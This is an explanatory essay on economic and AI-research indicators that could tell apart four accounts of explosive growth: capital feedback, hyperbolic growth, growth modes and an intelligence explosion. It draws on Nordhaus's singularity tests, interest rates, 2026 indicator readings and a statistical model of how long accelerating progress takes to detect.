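If machine intelligence is going to complete the loop of capital, economic statistics should eventually show it. All four accounts allow for very fast growth, so a boom alone would do little to distinguish them. The informative observations are those that one account predicts and another rules out, especially if they come early.

### What each account predicts

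| Account | Where the change shows first | Path of world growth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital feedback | Investment and capital's share of income, both rising for decades | No break when AI arrives | AI progress that speeds up while investment stands still |
| Hyperbolic growth | The number of minds, human or artificial, rising with output | The growth rate climbs smoothly as output grows | Many more minds at work and no faster growth |
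| Growth modes | A small sector already growing at the new rate | Steady for a long time, then a jump | A growth rate that climbs gradually over many doublings |
| Intelligence explosion | AI research, with few new chips and ever shorter rounds | Almost unchanged until AI spreads beyond the laboratories | Fully automated AI research whose progress soon fades |

The hyperbolic prediction is the easiest to put in numbers. In Roodman's fit, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. An economy growing 3% a year would reach 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two, and those doublings would take about 19 and 13 years. Now that birth rates have fallen, the prediction depends on AI systems replacing the inventors who were never born. If they do, growth should rise with the number of minds at work, regardless of who pays for them.

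The obvious candidate for the small, fast-growing sector in the growth-mode account is AI computing. Its effective capacity grows tenfold a year, so it doubles every 3.6 months, which is within the one to five months that Hanson's method gives once the industrial mode has a realistic doubling time. But this is growth in capacity, not in economic output. If a sector worth 0.5% of the world economy doubled in value every 3.6 months, it would equal the rest of the economy in a little over two years, so we would soon know whether output was growing that fast. Hanson's method has already given one wrong date, placing the transition around 2020.

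The capital-feedback account is harder to test because, as Land states it, it makes no prediction unique to it. Rising investment and a rising capital share would fit it, but they would also fit an intelligence explosion funded by investors, or a long increase in monopoly profits. The account also predicts no break in the trend when AI arrives, but so would someone who expects AI to matter very little.

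The account's defenders could accept a sharper version with two claims. The first is that AI progress depends on profitable investment. If investors lost faith and a laboratory's supply of chips stayed flat for two years, progress should then slow to whatever the existing chips allow, whereas with a strong enough software loop it would keep speeding up. The second is that each trip round the circuit needs less human labour than the last, which should show up in the share of spending that goes to wages.

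### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus designed the best-known set of tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether information technology was about to push growth across a threshold. The figures below are from the paper's 2017 version.

In his model, an economy produces output with labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment. The amount of labour is fixed, and information capital gets 10% more productive every year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, labour limits output. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and the growth rate of output approaches this:

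growth of output = h + s·(Y/K)

Here h is the 10% improvement, s is the share of output that people save, and Y/K is output per unit of capital, which itself grows 10% a year. If s·(Y/K) is 8% today, output grows 18% this year and about 32% a year a decade later. The growth rate keeps rising, but output never becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus instead uses "singularity" for the moment when growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing 200% a year by year 80, because output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

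He then looked for signs of this process in American data.

| Test | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Close to 1, and too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
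| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Do the statistics miss a surge in productivity? | No broad surge in the industries that buy the technology | Negative |

The last test is a response to an argument from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official figures overlook what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would show unexplained gains, but they did not.

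He also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods that technology makes cheaper, which would speed up growth even without any change in production. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending had moved slightly the other way, which took roughly 0.1% a year off growth. Even a large shift towards cheaper goods could not produce a singularity in his model.

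Hanson read the results as a rejection. His post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign, a little harsher than Nordhaus's own table, which lists three negatives and one ambiguous result. A commenter on the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* took the tests as real evidence against an early singularity and, judging only by economic arguments of this kind, put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%. The commenter also thought the tests relied on a fairly small amount of recent data and a very particular model of technological change.

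The century-long waiting times are the weakest part of Nordhaus's analysis, because he got them by extending past trends, while capital's share follows an S-curve in his own model. If AI computing earned 1% of national income, its effective quantity kept growing tenfold a year, and its elasticity of substitution with everything else were 1.25, its share would be about 1.6% after one year. A straight line through those two points would take over 130 years to reach 80%, but under the model's formula the share would be 9% after five years, 50% after ten and 80% after thirteen. Tenfold annual growth for that long would be astonishing, and with an elasticity below 1 the share would fall instead. Still, the example shows that the elasticity and the growth of computing matter far more than the share's current slope for how soon the share becomes large.

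Nordhaus's tests also cover only one mechanism, the replacement of labour by accumulated information capital, which he distinguishes from models in which research produces more research. They are therefore a fair test of a rigorous capital-feedback account, and most of the results went against it. But an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory without changing any of the six measures.

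### What interest rates could reveal

Financial markets might give an earlier warning, since investors act on what they expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in a 2025 paper that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect a catastrophe to kill them, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

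In a simple version of the rule, savers want a real return of 1% a year for waiting, plus another 1% for every 1% by which they expect incomes to grow. With growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% a year eight years from now, growth would average 7.6% a year over the next decade, and the ten-year real rate would be 8.6%.

But investors who gave the jump only a one-in-ten chance would accept about 3.4%. A heavily indebted government or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates by 0.4 percentage points. High rates would therefore be hard to explain without a widespread belief in fast growth, but a small rise could have many causes. Rates also measure only what investors believe, which may be wrong.

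Even a large rise in interest rates would not show which account was right, because investors would demand more interest whether they expected robots to multiply, a new growth mode to begin or automated research to spread through the economy. Only an explosion confined to software might leave rates unchanged, because it would not make most people much richer for some time.

### Economic readings in mid-2026

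The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues Nordhaus's project with twelve American indicators. It keeps three of his tests. It drops the elasticity because good estimates are hard to keep up to date, and the productivity that the statistics miss because nobody measures it regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but it should fall once machines can do nearly everything and each one produces more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

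As of 1 July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The table gives the most relevant readings.

| Indicator | Reading | Which account it favours | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | No break from recent levels | Growth modes, as part of a long steady period | Firms can take years to reorganize around a new technology |
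| Capital's share of income (the reverse of labour's) | Strong: a long rise continues | Capital feedback | Housing, monopoly profits and measurement |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral: flat or slightly falling | None, and it counts against capital feedback | Supply-chain data appear late |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild: high, but within its historical range | Any account with fast growth soon | Government borrowing and central banks |
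| Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild: back to the level of the early 2000s | Capital feedback or growth modes | The dot-com boom reached the same level |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong: a long rise continues | Capital feedback | The rise began long before modern AI |
| Electricity generation | Mild: slightly faster growth | Growth modes, if data centres cause it | Electric cars, heating and the weather |

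The two strong ratings need careful interpretation because the lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. It compares each series with simulations based on data up to 2019, in which any trend stops in 2010. A series counts as strong evidence if it ends up above 95% of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it ends up above 80%. Capital's share can therefore earn a strong rating by rising at the same pace as before. The capital-feedback account predicts this continuity, but whatever raised the share in the 1990s could also produce it.

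Some mild ratings are probably also due to luck. If nothing had changed and the twelve series were independent, two or three would land in the top fifth by chance. Six did, but several of them measure overlapping things, and stopping the trends in 2010 makes a high score more likely for any series that was already rising.

Capital's share along the supply chain deserves the most attention because it comes closest to measuring whether Land's circuit is closing. Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays $60 for parts and $10 in wages, and the other $30 goes to the owners of its machines and buildings. If $35 of the $60 ends up with the owners of capital at its suppliers and $25 with their workers, capital's share is 65%. At 100%, machines would make the machines with no human labour at any stage. In electronics, where automation might be expected to show first, the share has been flat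 or falling. The highest share in any American industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. Large profits on scarce AI chips should have raised the electronics share even without automation, so the lack of a rise is notable.

### Readings from inside AI research

An intelligence explosion should appear in measures of AI progress long before it appears in national accounts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that one such measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

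Growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete appears to have accelerated, but the acceleration may have stopped. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. The trend is therefore becoming hard to measure just when an intelligence explosion might start to change it.

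Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it is less likely than a single test to run out of hard tasks all at once. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026 Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 (150 points) to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167 points), the pace was about 16 points a year. This looks more like a single step up to a faster steady rate than like growth that feeds on itself. But the index has no natural unit, so steady gains on it could reflect accelerating gains in something more useful.

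The larger problem is that the laboratories' chips and staff grew quickly at the same time. The progress could be due to the money spent, which would fit capital feedback, or to the research that AI now does, which would fit an intelligence explosion. Telling the two apart would require a measure of how fast software improves when chips and staff stay fixed, and no laboratory publishes one.

Measures of AI's role in research don't fill the gap. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday by mid-August 2026. They point out that this figure isn't an estimate of research labour in the sense the models use, because an agent can run all day without finding anything. OpenAI's computing power was also growing, and people were still steering the work.

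### How long steady and accelerating growth look alike

Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to tell an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth if an observer could see every improvement in AI software on the day it happened. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies the software's capability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant under steady growth but shortens after each improvement in an explosion.

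For illustration, they take a software loop somewhat above the threshold, with λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the waits between improvements in the explosion average 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, adding up to 19 months. Under steady growth, every wait averages 4.5 months.

Real waits vary around those averages. Even in the steady case, about a quarter are shorter than 1.3 months, so a couple of quick improvements in a row could be luck. The observer has to collect enough waits to make luck an unlikely explanation. In the table, the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction.

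| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

In the doubling case, the observer can tell the two apart only after capability has grown 512-fold, when there is a 5% chance that less than a month remains. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer learns much sooner, because there are more waits between improvements to compare. The number of improvements needed grows more slowly than the signal weakens. If each improvement speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, the observer needs about four times as many.

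These figures are optimistic because they assume the observer knows the starting pace, exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and that any acceleration began on the first day of the record. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Li and colleagues also leave open the harder case in which the acceleration starts at an unknown date.

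People outside a laboratory see only a few model releases a year, each combining many improvements, which puts them closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Even counting ideas is difficult. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, but a day later the collection was down to 719 because three had depended on a sign error.

This affects how to read the steady rise of Epoch's index. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude led almost none of the company's AI research in February 2026, so any feedback from automated research has had at most eight months to appear. In the model, eight months is enough only if improvements are small and visible. The model also assumes that AI already does all the research, which makes its loop stronger than the real one. Eight months without visible acceleration are therefore very weak evidence against an intelligence explosion,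 and a few months of faster growth would be equally weak evidence for one.

Waiting for proof could leave too little time to respond. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the doubling case, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so such a government would already have missed that threshold.

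An explosion may also not have happened yet because it is slow to develop. Li and colleagues vary the ratio λ/β over one estimate's range of about 0.7 to 2.1. With full automation and no other obstacles, the ratio is above 1 in about 74% of cases. Among those, the median wait for an explosion is about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten, because a ratio barely above 1 produces growth that looks exponential for a long time.
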